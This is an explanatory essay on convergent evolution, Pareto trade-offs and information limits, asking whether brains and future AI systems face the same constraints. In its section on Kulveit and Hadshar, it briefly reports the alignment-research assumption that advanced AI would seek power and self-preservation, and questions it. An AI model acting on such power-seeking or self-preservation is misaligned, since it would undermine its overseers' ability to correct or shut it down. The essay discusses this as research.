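# Convergent evolution and whether all intelligent optimisers face the same trade-offs

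## The terms and the argument from convergence

Convergent evolution occurs when separate lineages evolve similar features that they did not inherit from a common ancestor. The standard example is the shark and the dolphin. Sharks are fish and dolphins are mammals whose ancestors lived on land, but both have a smooth body that tapers at each end and a tail that drives it forward. Water resists the movement of both according to the same physical laws, regardless of their ancestry. Other examples include the wings of birds, bats and insects, and the camera-like eyes of squid and vertebrates.

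The wider question is whether something similar holds for intelligence. Brains, computer chips and machine-learning systems all have limited energy, time and memory. If those limits push separate systems towards the same solutions, animals are evidence about artificial agents that nobody has built yet. Resemblances that have some other cause may not provide such evidence.

The swimmers resemble each other in their skeletons as well as their outlines. Motani and Shimada (2023), in *Skeletal convergence in thunniform sharks, ichthyosaurs, whales, and tunas*, compared the backbones of four groups of fast cruisers: tunas, lamnid sharks (the porbeagle's family), whales and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles). All four have thick backbones for their length. Their widest vertebra measures on average 9.1% of the length of the tail stem, against 4.9% in the other swimmers examined. Their backbone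 joints are also packed closely together where the tail fin begins, which lets the fin pivot. But only the sharks and ichthyosaurs have a row of wedge-shaped vertebrae that holds the fin at a fixed angle. Convergence is therefore a matter of degree, and can be strong in one part of an animal and absent in another.

### Convergence, shared ancestry and contingency

Convergence, stated so that it also covers machines, is the independent arrival of separate lineages or systems at a similar feature that none of them inherited or copied from a common source. The contrast is with shared ancestry, which biologists call homology. Horses, rhinoceroses and tapirs all have hooves, but *Hipparion tracks and horses' toes*, a study of how horses came to stand on a single toe, describes small hooves on every toe as the original condition of the whole group. Three kinds of hoofed animal therefore count as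 one event. Their success shows that hooves do no great harm. It does not show that hooves are the answer evolution keeps finding. (The example works only within a group like this one. Living hoofed mammals as a whole belong to two separate branches of the mammal tree, as Gheerbrant, Filippo and Schmitt (2016), in *Convergence of Afrotherian and Laurasiatherian Ungulate-Like Mammals*, point out.)

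For AI systems, common training data, code and designers are the equivalent of shared ancestry. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI employee who had trained many generative models and concluded that, given the same dataset and enough training, nearly all of them end at the same point. This is one person's impression, but if it is even roughly right, the agreement between two language models trained on the same internet text is more like the inherited similarity of the horse and the tapir than the convergence of the shark and the dolphin.

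Independence is a matter of degree. All known life is related, so no two lineages are strictly independent, an objection that *Addressing convergence in the emerging era of structural phylogenetics* raises against the usual definitions. The feature must have originated independently, but it may have developed from something the lineages inherited. Bats and birds both evolved wings from inherited forelimbs, while insects had no such limb to start from. Sharks and dolphins are both vertebrates, and *Flexibility of Heterocercal Tails*, a study of shark and ichthyosaur tails, attributes the similarity of such animals to the same physics acting on a fairly conserved vertebrate genome.

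Contingency is the dependence of an outcome on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. *Contingency*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, treats it as a relation between features, in which a feature X is contingent on an earlier feature Y if X would not have arisen without Y. A feature can therefore be both contingent and convergent, although people often use the terms as opposites, as when they cite Stephen Jay Gould's view that a replay of life's history would come out differently. Trees are convergent because tall woody plants evolved many times, but they all descend from the first plants with vessels for carrying water, which evolved only once. Trees were to be expected once vascular plants existed, but we can't tell whether they would have evolved otherwise. The shark's outline depends in the same way on a backbone, and squid and lobsters, which lack one, look nothing like sharks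 even though they hunt in the same sea.

### The search process and the agent

An optimiser is a system that searches for, or brings about, outcomes that score higher on some measure. The word covers both search processes and the agents they can produce, and conflating the two causes much confusion. Natural selection is a search process in which variants that leave more offspring become more common. A shark is an agent produced by that search, and it pursues fish rather than a better body plan. In machine learning, the search process is training, usually by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. The trained network may be an agent with its own aims, which need not match the score used in training.

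Drag limits the shark, while natural selection is limited by the need for every intermediate form to survive and breed. *Transition Processes in Technological Systems*, a comparison of evolution with engineering, repeats the zoologist G. Osche's remark that nature cannot put up a sign reading "closed for reconstruction". Engineers can take a system out of use while they rebuild it. A feature that keeps turning up in animals may therefore be the best one available, or only the one that natural selection could reach. *What can be learned by scanning the genome for molecular convergence* likewise suggests that repeated evolution may reflect a common limitation on selection, with better solutions left unfound.

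### The argument and its premises

The argument from convergence runs as follows. "Substrate" here means the physical material in which a system is realised, such as neurons or silicon.

1. Systems of separate origin show similar solutions to a problem.
2. A limit that they share explains the similarity better than ancestry, copying or chance.
3. That limit does not depend on the substrate.
4. Future artificial agents will fall under the limit, and training or competition will press them hard enough to reach the solution.

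So future artificial agents will have the solution too.

Whether two things are similar enough to count as convergent is partly a question of measurement. Speed and Arbuckle (2016), in *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution*, argue that biologists should measure both how often convergence happens and how strong it is. A test can detect convergence even when it is weak. *A new, fast method to search for morphological convergence with shape data* represents each animal's jaw shape as a direction in a space of possible shapes and compares directions by the angle between them, with zero for a perfect match. The average angle between grazing relatives of cattle and grazing relatives of horses was 77.5 degrees. The test counts this as convergence because the angle is smaller than chance would produce (p = 0.001), but an angle this large means the jaw shapes are still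 very different.

It is harder to establish why species converged than to show that they are similar. Sharks and dolphins are usually said to share a torpedo shape because it takes less energy to move through water. Gutarra, Moon and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of body plan evolution on the hydrodynamic drag and energy requirements*, tested this explanation on ichthyosaurs, which began long and lizard-shaped and became fish-shaped. They simulated the flow of water around digital models of nine species and a bottlenose dolphin. At equal volume, the fish-shaped bodies took no less energy to move than the early ones. Size and swimming style mattered far more. Doubling an animal's length cut the drag per unit of volume by about 55%, and beating the tail can take up to half as much energy as wriggling the whole body. The models were rigid, so the simulations leave out how a flexing body affects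 the water. Still, the results suggest that the usual explanation is wrong for ichthyosaurs, and that the deep body came along with tail-driven swimming or helped to keep the animals warm. Physics probably does explain the convergence, but someone who identifies the wrong physical limit will also be wrong about which other systems it applies to.

For AI, the main rival explanation for convergence is that the systems learned from a common source. *An ontology of representations*, an essay sceptical that all capable systems discover one true structure of the world, argues that current models converge on the human-scale world as filtered by human instruments and theories. If so, agreement among such models, or between them and people, would be little evidence of what a system with other data would learn.

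Drag passes the substrate test because water resists steel as well as flesh, but nerve conduction speed fails because a chip has no nerves. A more promising candidate for minds is the fact that thinking uses resources. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 essay that extends the shark-and-dolphin argument to the concepts learners form, starts from the point that computation uses resources in any physical system, and derives from this a general pressure to compress what one knows.

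That essay also includes a condition that the four premises leave out. It predicts convergence where learners have similar data, pressures and tasks, and where the space of solutions is "somewhat limited". Without some such condition, the conclusion does not follow, because every system can face the same limit and there can still be several good ways to deal with it.

### Same limits, same trade-offs, same designs

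People often use the same name for three different claims. The weakest is that all optimisers face the same limits. A stronger claim is that they face the same trade-offs. A trade-off exists when, among the best feasible designs, gaining on one goal means losing on another. The strongest claim is that all optimisers end up with the same designs.

Marine reptiles show how the claim about limits can hold while the claim about designs fails. Ichthyosaurs and plesiosaurs both descended from land animals and moved into the open sea in the age of the dinosaurs. *Large size in aquatic tetrapods compensates for high drag* describes the traits they came to share, including medium to large bodies, fast metabolisms, some control of body temperature, and swimming by means of lift, the force that also holds up a wing. Although they lived in the same physical medium, ichthyosaurs got their lift from a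 crescent-shaped tail on a stiff body, while plesiosaurs in effect flew underwater with four large flippers. No living animal is built like a plesiosaur. As the paper's title indicates, a large body can make up for the drag of extreme proportions, so an animal with an awkward shape can still succeed.

A common limit does not even guarantee a trade-off. All swimmers are subject to the same hydrodynamics, but Gutarra and colleagues found no relationship between drag and the ratio of length to width when they compared modelled bodies at equal volume, with ratios from 4.4 to 9. Within that range, a swimmer could depart from the ideal ratio with little or no extra drag.

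Some biologists defend a claim close to the strongest one. Klimentidis (2012) reports in *On the Limits of Diversity* that George McGhee, in his book *Convergent Evolution*, treats the forms of life as limited on this planet, and possibly on others, because there are only so many ecological niches to fill. Plesiosaurs are a problem for that view unless one defines niches very narrowly, and the narrower the niches are, the less we can infer from them about a machine.

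### Kulveit and Hadshar's alien scientist

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023), in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, brought the argument to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. They imagine an alien scientist from another universe who has three-dimensional models of Earth's animals and some evolutionary history, but no knowledge of our physics. They guess that the alien could work out a fair amount of that physics from convergence alone. They argue that people who study AI are in a similar position, because the "physics" of intelligence is largely unknown but its products can be observed. The ichthyosaur simulations suggest one way the alien could go wrong. It might well infer from the many torpedo-shaped animals that the change to this shape reduced drag, when it did not.

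Kulveit and Hadshar use three terms. The attractor state is the solution on which lineages converge, such as the body shape shared by sharks and dolphins. The selection pressure is what moves them towards it, in this case the need for speed and economy in water. The basin of convergence is the range of starting points and conditions from which selection leads to that solution, in this case roughly that of a vertebrate hunting fish in a certain way. An attractor covers only some features, so there is no reason to expect sharks and dolphins to share an immune system. Prediction is easy inside a basin, but Kulveit and Hadshar admit that its edge is hard to find. They propose either looking for attractors that recur across biology, culture, technology and software, or guessing at a pressure, working out where it should apply and then checking. Advanced AI is more likely to fall inside the basin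 the further back one has to go to find what a convergence depends on.

They offer four candidates, and the support for them is uneven.

Multicellularity evolved independently at least about 11 times. One proposed explanation is that cells gain from specialising and trading, as when some take over movement and others digestion. On this account, collections of AI systems might merge into larger wholes for the same reason, but the pressure to merge would be weaker if an individual's capacity were easy to enlarge or the parts were hard to coordinate. The first condition may well apply to software that can run on more hardware, so it is an open question whether AI systems would face the same pressure.

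A system has agency, in their sense, if describing it in terms of its goals is a useful way to predict it, a definition that follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Many animals qualify, but only weakly, because predicting them usually also requires knowing their habits and instincts. Their tentative explanation is that pursuing goals consistently takes a lot of information processing and often brings too little benefit to justify it. If so, the degree of agency depends on the resources that processing requires, and an agent that needs fewer resources to compute might develop a different degree of agency.

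Higher intelligence evolved separately in primates, crows and their relatives, whales and elephants, among others. One hypothesis is that modelling a fixed environment soon brings too little benefit to justify a brain that uses a lot of energy, while modelling rivals who are also becoming more intelligent keeps bringing enough. All of these animals are social. Octopuses fit the hypothesis less well because they are intelligent but mostly solitary, and Kulveit and Hadshar do not claim that social life was the only pressure.

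They acknowledge that sentience is the most speculative of the four. They give no count of independent origins and instead cite work relating theories of consciousness to machine-learning architectures. They include sentience because, if whatever makes a being matter morally is convergent, people might build such beings and mistreat them without knowing it.

The post uses convergence to predict what advanced AI will be like, and to question three convergences that alignment research already takes for granted: that sufficiently intelligent systems will have coherent goals, that they will seek power and self-preservation because these help with almost any goal, and that different minds will divide the world into the same concepts. For each, Kulveit and Hadshar write that the basin may not extend to advanced AI, or that the pressure may be too weak to dominate the many others. The weak agency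 of most animals is a reason to take this seriously.

They concede that biology is very different from AI, but reply that evolution searched among control algorithms and ways of processing information as well as among bodies. This only partly helps, because the substrate limited the search to algorithms that biological circuits could run.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes up the second, more sceptical use. Ordinary image classifiers label photographs of apples as people do, but adding a faint pattern of noise can make them classify an apple as a toaster with high confidence. Classifiers trained to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image are much harder to fool, and the changes that do fool them make sense to people. For example, adding a dark contour to a cloud turns it into a mountain, with the white as snow. Human-like visual concepts therefore seem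 convergent for systems trained on such pictures, but only under a constraint about scale that standard networks lack. One reader of the essay objected that the idea is persuasive only if the shared pressures are close to universal, such as the pressure to predict well and to save time and memory. Each further condition that learners must share makes the convergence more believable but less useful for predicting a mind unlike ours.

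## Limits that bind every optimiser and limits that depend on its substrate

The argument from convergence depends on limits that animals and machines share. Some limits hold for anything that processes information, some for any physical system, and some only for brains or only for chips. The Pareto front is the usual tool for describing the trade-offs that these limits create.

### The Pareto front

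Let *f*₁(*x*), …, *f*ₖ(*x*) be the scores of a design *x* on *k* goals, where higher is better. Design *x* dominates design *y* if it scores at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of feasible designs that no other feasible design dominates.

Suppose an engineer can build four drones, and cares only about their speed and flying time.

| Drone | Speed (metres per second) | Flying time (minutes) |
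|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 15 | 25 |
| C | 12 | 20 |
| D | 8 | 40 |

B dominates C because it is faster and flies for longer. A, B and D form the front. Moving from B to A gains 5 metres per second and loses 15 minutes of flight time, or 3 minutes for each extra metre per second. Moving from D to B loses only about 2.1 minutes for each. Buyers facing this same front can want different drones, depending on how much flight time they would give up for an extra metre per second. A suits those who would give up more than 3 minutes, D suits those who would give up less than 2.1, and B suits anyone in between.

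A battery that doubled every flying time would move the whole front. Two systems, such as a brain and a chip, could therefore differ either because they sit at different points on the same front or because they have different fronts.

Biologists rarely know how much each ability adds to an animal's fitness, meaning its success in leaving offspring. *Evolutionary Tradeoffs between Economy and Effectiveness in Biological Homeostasis Systems* explains that they can still use the front by assuming only that fitness rises with performance at each task. Exactly how much each task contributes then determines which point on the front selection favours.

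### Mathematical, physical and local limits

Mathematical limits follow from the definition of a problem, so they apply to every substrate. One example is the rate-distortion function, which gives the smallest average error any system can achieve when reproducing a quantity from a given number of bits. Another is Bode's integral, which limits how far feedback can suppress disturbances.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, is a mathematical limit on search. Any two search methods that never test the same point twice do equally well after the same number of tests, when their results are averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of points.

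For example, if there are three points and each scores 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments of scores. Any method that tests two points will find a 1 in six of the eight, even if it uses the first result to decide where to look next. The first result provides no information about the other points because, whatever it is, half of the assignments that remain possible put a 1 at any given untested point.

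Some search methods can still work better than others in practice. Almost all the assignments of scores to designs in the theorem's average have no pattern, like tables of random numbers. But in real problems, similar designs often have similar scores, and a method that uses this will do better than one that doesn't. The theorem also counts only tests, not the computation a method needs to choose them. It does imply that a method can beat blind search only on problems that fit the method's assumptions.

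No single optimiser is therefore best for all problems, so lineages have no universal best design to converge on. Optimisers in the same world may still converge on methods that suit that world's regularities. But an agent whose problems have a different structure is less likely to resemble them, even if it runs on the same hardware.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 of heat, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasure turns two possible states of a memory into one, which lowers the memory's entropy, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much, whatever the memory is made of.

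Landauer's bound depends on temperature, and is about ten times lower at 30 K than at room temperature. Some electronics can work at 30 K, unlike brains, but cooling them also takes energy. The bound applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle avoid it. Brains and ordinary chips both use far more energy than the bound requires, so it explains little about how either is built today.

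Signal delay is a more immediate physical limit. No signal can travel faster than light, which moves at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a larger system needs more time to coordinate its parts.

Local limits come from a particular substrate or way of making things. Blood has to bring oxygen and sugar to every part of a brain. Chip factories build circuits in thin layers on flat wafers, which restricts where the wires can run. A local limit can produce strong convergence among the systems that share it. If every animal brain needs a blood supply, separate lineages may keep evolving the same way to reduce the blood their brains need, but machines don't face this limit.

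The three kinds of limit act together. When a system stores and erases information, mathematics determines how much accuracy each bit can provide, physics sets the minimum energy needed to erase that bit, and local conditions determine how much energy the system actually uses.

### When bits become cheaper

Suppose an agent has to keep track of some quantity, such as the distance to food, that follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance σ². The agent encodes it with *R* bits. The smallest possible mean squared error is

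*D* = σ² · 2^(−2*R*).

Each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter of what it was, so the first bit removes three quarters of σ² and the second only three sixteenths. If λ is the price of a bit, in the same units as the error, the agent should minimise

*D* + λ*R* = σ² · 2^(−2*R*) + λ*R*.

At the minimum, one more small fraction of a bit costs exactly as much as it saves. Setting the derivative with respect to *R* to zero gives 2 ln 2 · *D* = λ, so the best error and the number of bits are

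*D* = λ / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72λ, and *R* = ½ log₂(σ² / *D*).

This holds when 0.72λ is below σ². Otherwise the penalty per bit, λ, is too high, and the agent should use no bits on the quantity and guess its average.

If the penalty per bit falls 100-fold, the best error also falls 100-fold, and the agent needs only ½ log₂ 100, or about 3.3, more bits. With σ² = 1, an agent with a penalty of 0.1 per bit should use about 1.9 bits and accept an error of 0.072. An agent with a penalty of 0.001 per bit should use about 5.2 bits and accept an error of 0.00072. These two designs are different points on the same curve.

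When the agents have several quantities to track, they also differ in which ones they represent. If the quantities are independent and errors in them matter equally, the rule is to encode each one until its error falls to 0.72λ, and to ignore any whose variance is already below that.

| Variance of the quantity | Bits used at a price of 0.1 | Bits used at a price of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
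| 0.1 | 0.24 | 3.6 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.24 |

The agent that needs more resources per bit has no record of the third quantity. Someone who studied only such agents might conclude that minds don't represent it, but the agent that needs fewer resources per bit does.

The formula is a lower bound, which encoders can approach by encoding many values together. An encoder that uses one bit to encode a single value has an error of at least about 0.36σ², compared with the formula's 0.25σ². An animal that has to respond to each reading immediately can't wait to collect a batch, so a limit on time can keep its error above the bound.

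The two agents share a curve only when error is plotted against bits. If the 100-fold difference between them is in the energy each bit takes, one agent gets 100 times as many bits from the same energy, and its curve of error against energy is lower everywhere. Whether two systems "face the same trade-off" can therefore depend on which resource is plotted against error.

### Size and delay

Suppose a signal must cross a system within 15 milliseconds. In a nerve that conducts at 10 metres per second, it can travel 15 centimetres, about the length of a human brain. At the speed of light, it can travel 4,500 kilometres, so a machine could in principle be the size of a continent and still meet the deadline. In both cases, larger systems have longer delays.

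The limit on a machine's size depends as much on how quickly its parts must exchange signals as on the substrate that carries them. A processor that takes a billion steps per second has one nanosecond for each, and light travels only 30 centimetres in that time. If all the parts have to exchange signals at every step, the machine can't be much larger than a brain. Fast signals nearly remove the size limit for a machine that acts at an animal's pace, but the limit returns if the machine uses its speed to think faster.

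### Looking for trade-offs in animal data

In the examples so far, the trade-off was known and the best designs followed from it. Biologists usually have to work backwards, inferring the trade-offs from measurements of animals. Shoval and colleagues (2012), in *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space*, proposed that trade-offs leave a recognisable shape in these measurements.

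"Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space" treats each animal as a point in a space whose axes are traits, such as the length and depth of a beak. Each task has a single best set of traits, called the archetype, and performance falls with distance from it. With two tasks, the best compromises lie on the straight line between the two archetypes. Any point off the line is further from both archetypes than the nearest point on the line, so it is worse at both tasks and selection should remove it. The same reasoning gives a triangle for three tasks and a tetrahedron for four, with a specialist at each corner.

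Every animal on the front is then a weighted average of the archetypes. An archetype has more weight when its task matters more to fitness where the animal lives, and when performance at that task drops more steeply with distance from the archetype. The edges are straight only if distance is measured the same way for every task. Otherwise they bend, but the corners generally remain. *Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy*, a review about modelling neurons, points out that these shapes should appear in plots of traits but not in plots of performance.

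The best-known case is Darwin's finches of the Galápagos. Shoval and colleagues took five beak and body measurements from an earlier study of ground finches. Two combined measures, one mostly of size and the other of beak shape, accounted for 99% of the variation, so the measurements lay close to a plane, where they filled a triangle. The cactus finch, which has a long beak for probing after insects and nectar, was near one corner. The large ground finch, which crushes large hard seeds, was near another, and the small ground finch, which eats small soft seeds, was near the third. The triangle was statistically significant when tested against 10,000 randomly shuffled data sets (p < 0.0001).

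Edelaar (2013), in *Comment on "Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space"*, objected that this kind of test assumes independent data points, which most and possibly all of the examples lack. The finch data cover many birds but only six species. Birds of one species are alike because they are related, so the data contain at most six independent points. Three of these lie near the corners, which leaves little to test.

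Shoval and colleagues answered in *Response to comment on "Evolutionary trade-offs, Pareto optimality"* (2013) that new statistical tests removed this concern and still supported their predictions. Sun and Zhang objected in *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference* (2021) that the new finch test showed only that the real measurements fit on a plane better than shuffled ones do. Almost any set of biological traits would pass such a test, because traits tend to vary together whether or not there is a trade-off, as when bigger birds have bigger beaks.

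Sun and Zhang then tested ParTI (Pareto Task Inference), a program that Shoval's group had developed to find these shapes. They simulated 100 species whose traits changed by chance along a family tree, with no selection and so no trade-offs. ParTI reported a significant front in 75 of 100 such data sets, when an accurate test would have done so in about 5. This happened because related species form clusters, and three clusters are enough to make a triangle. When all the simulated species were equally related, ParTI reported no significant fronts.

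Researchers often check a triangle by looking for features that are common near each corner and suggest a task, as diet does for the finches. This check did not help, because in 72 of the 75 false cases every corner had some feature of its own, even though those features had also evolved by chance.

Another problem was that ParTI's users have to choose how to prepare their data. With random traits and no family tree, the program found false fronts 4% of the time. The figure rose to 81% when Sun and Zhang tried ten cut-offs for which traits to leave out and counted a front if any of them produced one. They concluded that almost all the fronts reported with ParTI should count as false until better methods confirm them, though they still consider Pareto optimality a valuable idea.

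Shoval's former group replied in *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference* (Adler, Tendler and colleagues, 2021), calling the criticisms baseless. They say Sun and Zhang's search through cut-offs doesn't resemble what researchers did, since the published studies checked that their results held under other reasonable choices. They also introduced a control for ancestry that swaps traits only between the closest relatives on the tree. This leaves the broad clusters in place, so a triangle that results from those clusters alone will still appear after the swapping and fail the test. Two published triangles passed, those for the shells of ammonites (extinct relatives of squid), with p = 0.012, and for the body mass and lifespan of mammals, with p = 0.024. The reply gives no new result for the finches.

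The ammonites are the most interesting case for convergence. Mass extinctions about 359 and 252 million years ago left only five and two genera in the data, respectively, and both times the survivors' descendants spread out and filled statistically the same triangle. A test by other researchers that also accounts for the family tree had found no significant front in the ammonites, mammals or finches. Adler and colleagues object that this test can miss real triangles because it compares the real data with artificial triangles that are 13 times larger on average.

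This reply answers part of the criticism. Swapping traits between close relatives controls for ancestry, but it also breaks any link between traits that comes from how bodies grow. A low p-value could therefore reflect such a link rather than a trade-off. Limits on how a shell can grow might also explain why the ammonites refilled their triangle. The finches remain weak evidence for the theory, even though *ParTIpy*, a 2026 software package for the method, presents their beaks as a classical example of a trade-off.

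Measuring performance would be more convincing than fitting shapes. Shoval and colleagues list results that would refute a proposed front, such as an animal from the middle that does a task better than the supposed specialist, or a mutant that is better at every task than anything in nature. They also suggest letting a mutant that is worse at every task evolve in the laboratory, where it should move towards the front. Such tests are often difficult with animals, but engineers can build poor designs on purpose and score them directly.

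### A shared frontier for brains and AI

In the preprint *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) make the much broader claim that brains and artificial neural networks come to encode the world in similar ways because both have to predict it with limited resources while conditions keep changing. They treat differences between the two, such as brains sending few signals while artificial networks often have many units active at once, as different points on a "shared frontier".

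Their mechanism starts from a simple case in which a system has to predict an outcome from two cues. One cue is always right, while the other is right in some contexts and exactly wrong in others. The system can't observe the context directly. A system that relies on the unreliable cue makes errors every time the context changes, so its total extra loss grows in proportion to time. A system that uses the reliable cue incurs extra loss mainly from learning it, and under standard assumptions that loss grows only with the logarithm of time.

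A system could also keep the unreliable cue and store a correction for each context. If each correction takes 10 units of resources and learning the reliable rule takes 1,000, corrections take fewer resources for fewer than 100 contexts, and the rule takes fewer for more than 100. Dittrich and Kinne therefore predict that systems that meet enough contexts will settle on what stays true across all of them.

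This mathematics applies to any substrate, but where the crossover falls depends on the resources that patches need relative to rules. If patches alone needed 100 times fewer resources, the crossover would move from 100 contexts to 10,000. It would stay at 100 if rules also needed 100 times fewer. Nobody can infer the ratio between the two from the fact that computation in general takes fewer resources in a machine. Dittrich and Kinne accept that if patches needed very few resources, the crossover could lie beyond anything a network meets in training. Under their account, brains and machines could therefore face the same trade-off and resolve it differently.

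Dittrich and Kinne use "shared frontier" to mean that the trade-offs in brains and networks have the same overall shape, including the crossover. This is a weaker claim than the phrase suggests, since they don't plot the two on the same axes. They say explicitly that they assume no exchange rate between the chemical energy that cells use and the arithmetic operations of a computer. As the bit-price example showed, two systems can have identical curves in bits and very different ones in joules.

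One suggested score for comparing substrates has no units. It is the gap between a system's prediction error and the lowest error observed with the same resources, divided by the gap between a simple baseline's error and that lowest error. A score near 0 means the system is close to the best known. But if brains and networks each have their own resource scale and their own best performers, the score shows only how close each system comes to the best of its kind. On a similar measure, the fastest human runner and the fastest horse would both score 0, but this would not show that people and horses have the same limits on speed.

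Dittrich and Kinne propose several tests that could count against their theory. One would train at least 50 variants of a network and check whether those that predict more efficiently also perform better on altered images. A correlation below 0.2 would undermine the theory. Another would test people on a task in which a helpful cue keeps reversing while a reliable rule stays the same. These are reasonable tests of the mechanism within each substrate, but the preprint reports no results from them and no measurement that puts brains and machines on a common scale.

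The preprint also calls the differences between brains and networks "confirmations" of its account. They would confirm it if researchers had used the theory to predict them from resource use measured beforehand. Without such predictions, the theory can explain any similarity by the shared frontier and any difference by a different position on it. To test the shared frontier itself, researchers would have to measure the resources that signals and patches use in a brain and in a network, then predict from those measurements how the two should differ.

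## How repeatable evolution is, in organisms and in software

If a shared limit pushes separate systems towards the same solution, evolution should give similar results when it runs more than once. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to the distant past and replaying it. He doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would reappear, and thought that nobody could perform the experiment. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that Gould described two versions of the experiment. In one, the rerun starts from exactly the same conditions, so any difference comes from chance. In the other, the starting conditions differ slightly, and the question is how much that difference matters later. Biologists have since tried both versions on a small scale.

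The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues that evolution has already repeated some of its results. In *Evolution* (2010), he points to flight, which evolved at least twice and possibly four times among the theropods, the dinosaurs from which birds descend. He also describes bacterial compartments with protein shells built much like the coats of viruses. He infers from many such cases that evolution has few options and is largely predictable.

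A list of convergences can't show how common convergence is, because it leaves out the times when it didn't happen. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) makes this criticism of Conway Morris and describes a more systematic count by Geerat Vermeij. Of 78 major innovations in the history of life, Vermeij found that 55 had evolved more than once. The other 23 are older on average, so some of them may also have evolved more than once without leaving a trace of the other origins. Some of the 55 may depend on genes that the lineages inherited from a common ancestor.

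Even a complete count of innovations would miss lineages that solved the same problem differently. Woodpeckers dig grubs out of dead wood with their beaks. The aye-aye, a lemur that lives in much the same way, pulls them out with a long thin finger.

### Lenski's twelve populations

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Each day, researchers move a hundredth of every population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. Every 500 generations, they freeze samples that they can revive later.

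Blount, Lenski and Losos report that after more than 65,000 generations, all 12 populations grew faster than their ancestor, had larger cells and were much fitter in these conditions. Helpful mutations had often appeared in the same genes, but rarely at the same position in the DNA. Half the populations had evolved much higher mutation rates. Most had similar fitness on glucose, but they differed considerably when researchers gave them other foods. Similar fitness in the environment where they evolved was therefore a poor guide to how they behaved elsewhere.

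One population was a large exception to the general similarity. The liquid has always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. Shortly before generation 31,500, some cells in this population gained a weak ability to do so. After generation 33,000, improved citrate users took over most of the population, which grew several-fold. The other 11 populations had still not evolved the ability after 30 years.

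The ability to use citrate either needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or it needed earlier mutations that happened to accumulate in that population. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008) by reviving frozen ancestors and letting them evolve again. If one rare mutation had been enough, early and late ancestors should have produced citrate users equally often. Only ancestors from generation 20,000 or later produced any, and they did so rarely, so the population's history had made the innovation more likely. Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations.

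Conway Morris accepts that this contingency is genuine, but considers it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and so can some wild *E. coli* that picked up the necessary genes from other bacteria. He is right if the question is whether some microbe will eventually use citrate, since a rare event becomes likely when enough lineages have enough time. But the contingency matters for predicting what one particular lineage will do. Lenski's group saw citrate use evolve in only one flask out of 12.

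Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, raise a different objection, that the rarity of citrate use in Lenski's experiment was an artefact of the experiment's conditions. They kept *E. coli* for weeks in liquids where citrate was the only food or by far the most plentiful one, and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some from the same strain that Lenski had started with. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations, and improved versions appeared within 100.

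These results are compatible with the replays. A cell that could use citrate had almost no competition in Van Hofwegen's flasks, but in Lenski's it had to compete with cells that were rapidly getting better at using glucose. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that weak citrate use would have helped the original ancestor slightly, but the early glucose specialists would have driven such mutants out. For a time, the mutations that improved growth on glucose made citrate use harmful.

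Stronger selection for a feature can therefore make its evolution less contingent. In Kulveit and Hadshar's terms, direct selection for citrate use gave it a wider basin of convergence. To predict that a future system will have a useful feature, one would also need to know whether the first, weak version of that feature brings any advantage.

### Separating adaptation, chance and history

In 1995, Michael Travisano and colleagues designed an experiment that separates three influences on evolution. They took one clone from each of Lenski's 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, and founded three new populations from each clone. These 36 populations then evolved for 1,000 generations on maltose, another sugar.

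Let *y*<sub>*ij*</sub> be the fitness of the *j*th population founded from clone *i*. It can be written as

*y*<sub>*ij*</sub> = μ + *h*<sub>*i*</sub> + *c*<sub>*ij*</sub>,

where μ is the average over all populations, *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the amount by which the populations from clone *i* differ from that average, and *c*<sub>*ij*</sub> is what remains. The change in μ during the experiment measures adaptation. Variation in *h* measures history, because it reflects what happened to the founders beforehand. Variation in *c* measures chance, because populations with the same founder had the same past and the same environment.

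The clones differed greatly in fitness when first exposed to maltose, but after 1,000 generations their descendants had nearly the same fitness. Adaptation had removed most of the effect of history on fitness. History still had more effect on cell size, which matters less to fitness. Blount, Lenski and Losos report that later experiments of this kind often found the same convergence in fitness, though genetic differences remained. They also found that selection is less able to make populations converge when they have been separated for longer or have lived in more different environments.

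Biologists can run the same kind of experiment on digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Researchers control every condition and can reconstruct the programs' whole ancestry. Daniel Wagenaar and Christoph Adami (2004) moved populations of these programs into environments that rewarded different computations. The programs adapted quickly, but their history still affected their fitness, especially when the new environment resembled the old one.

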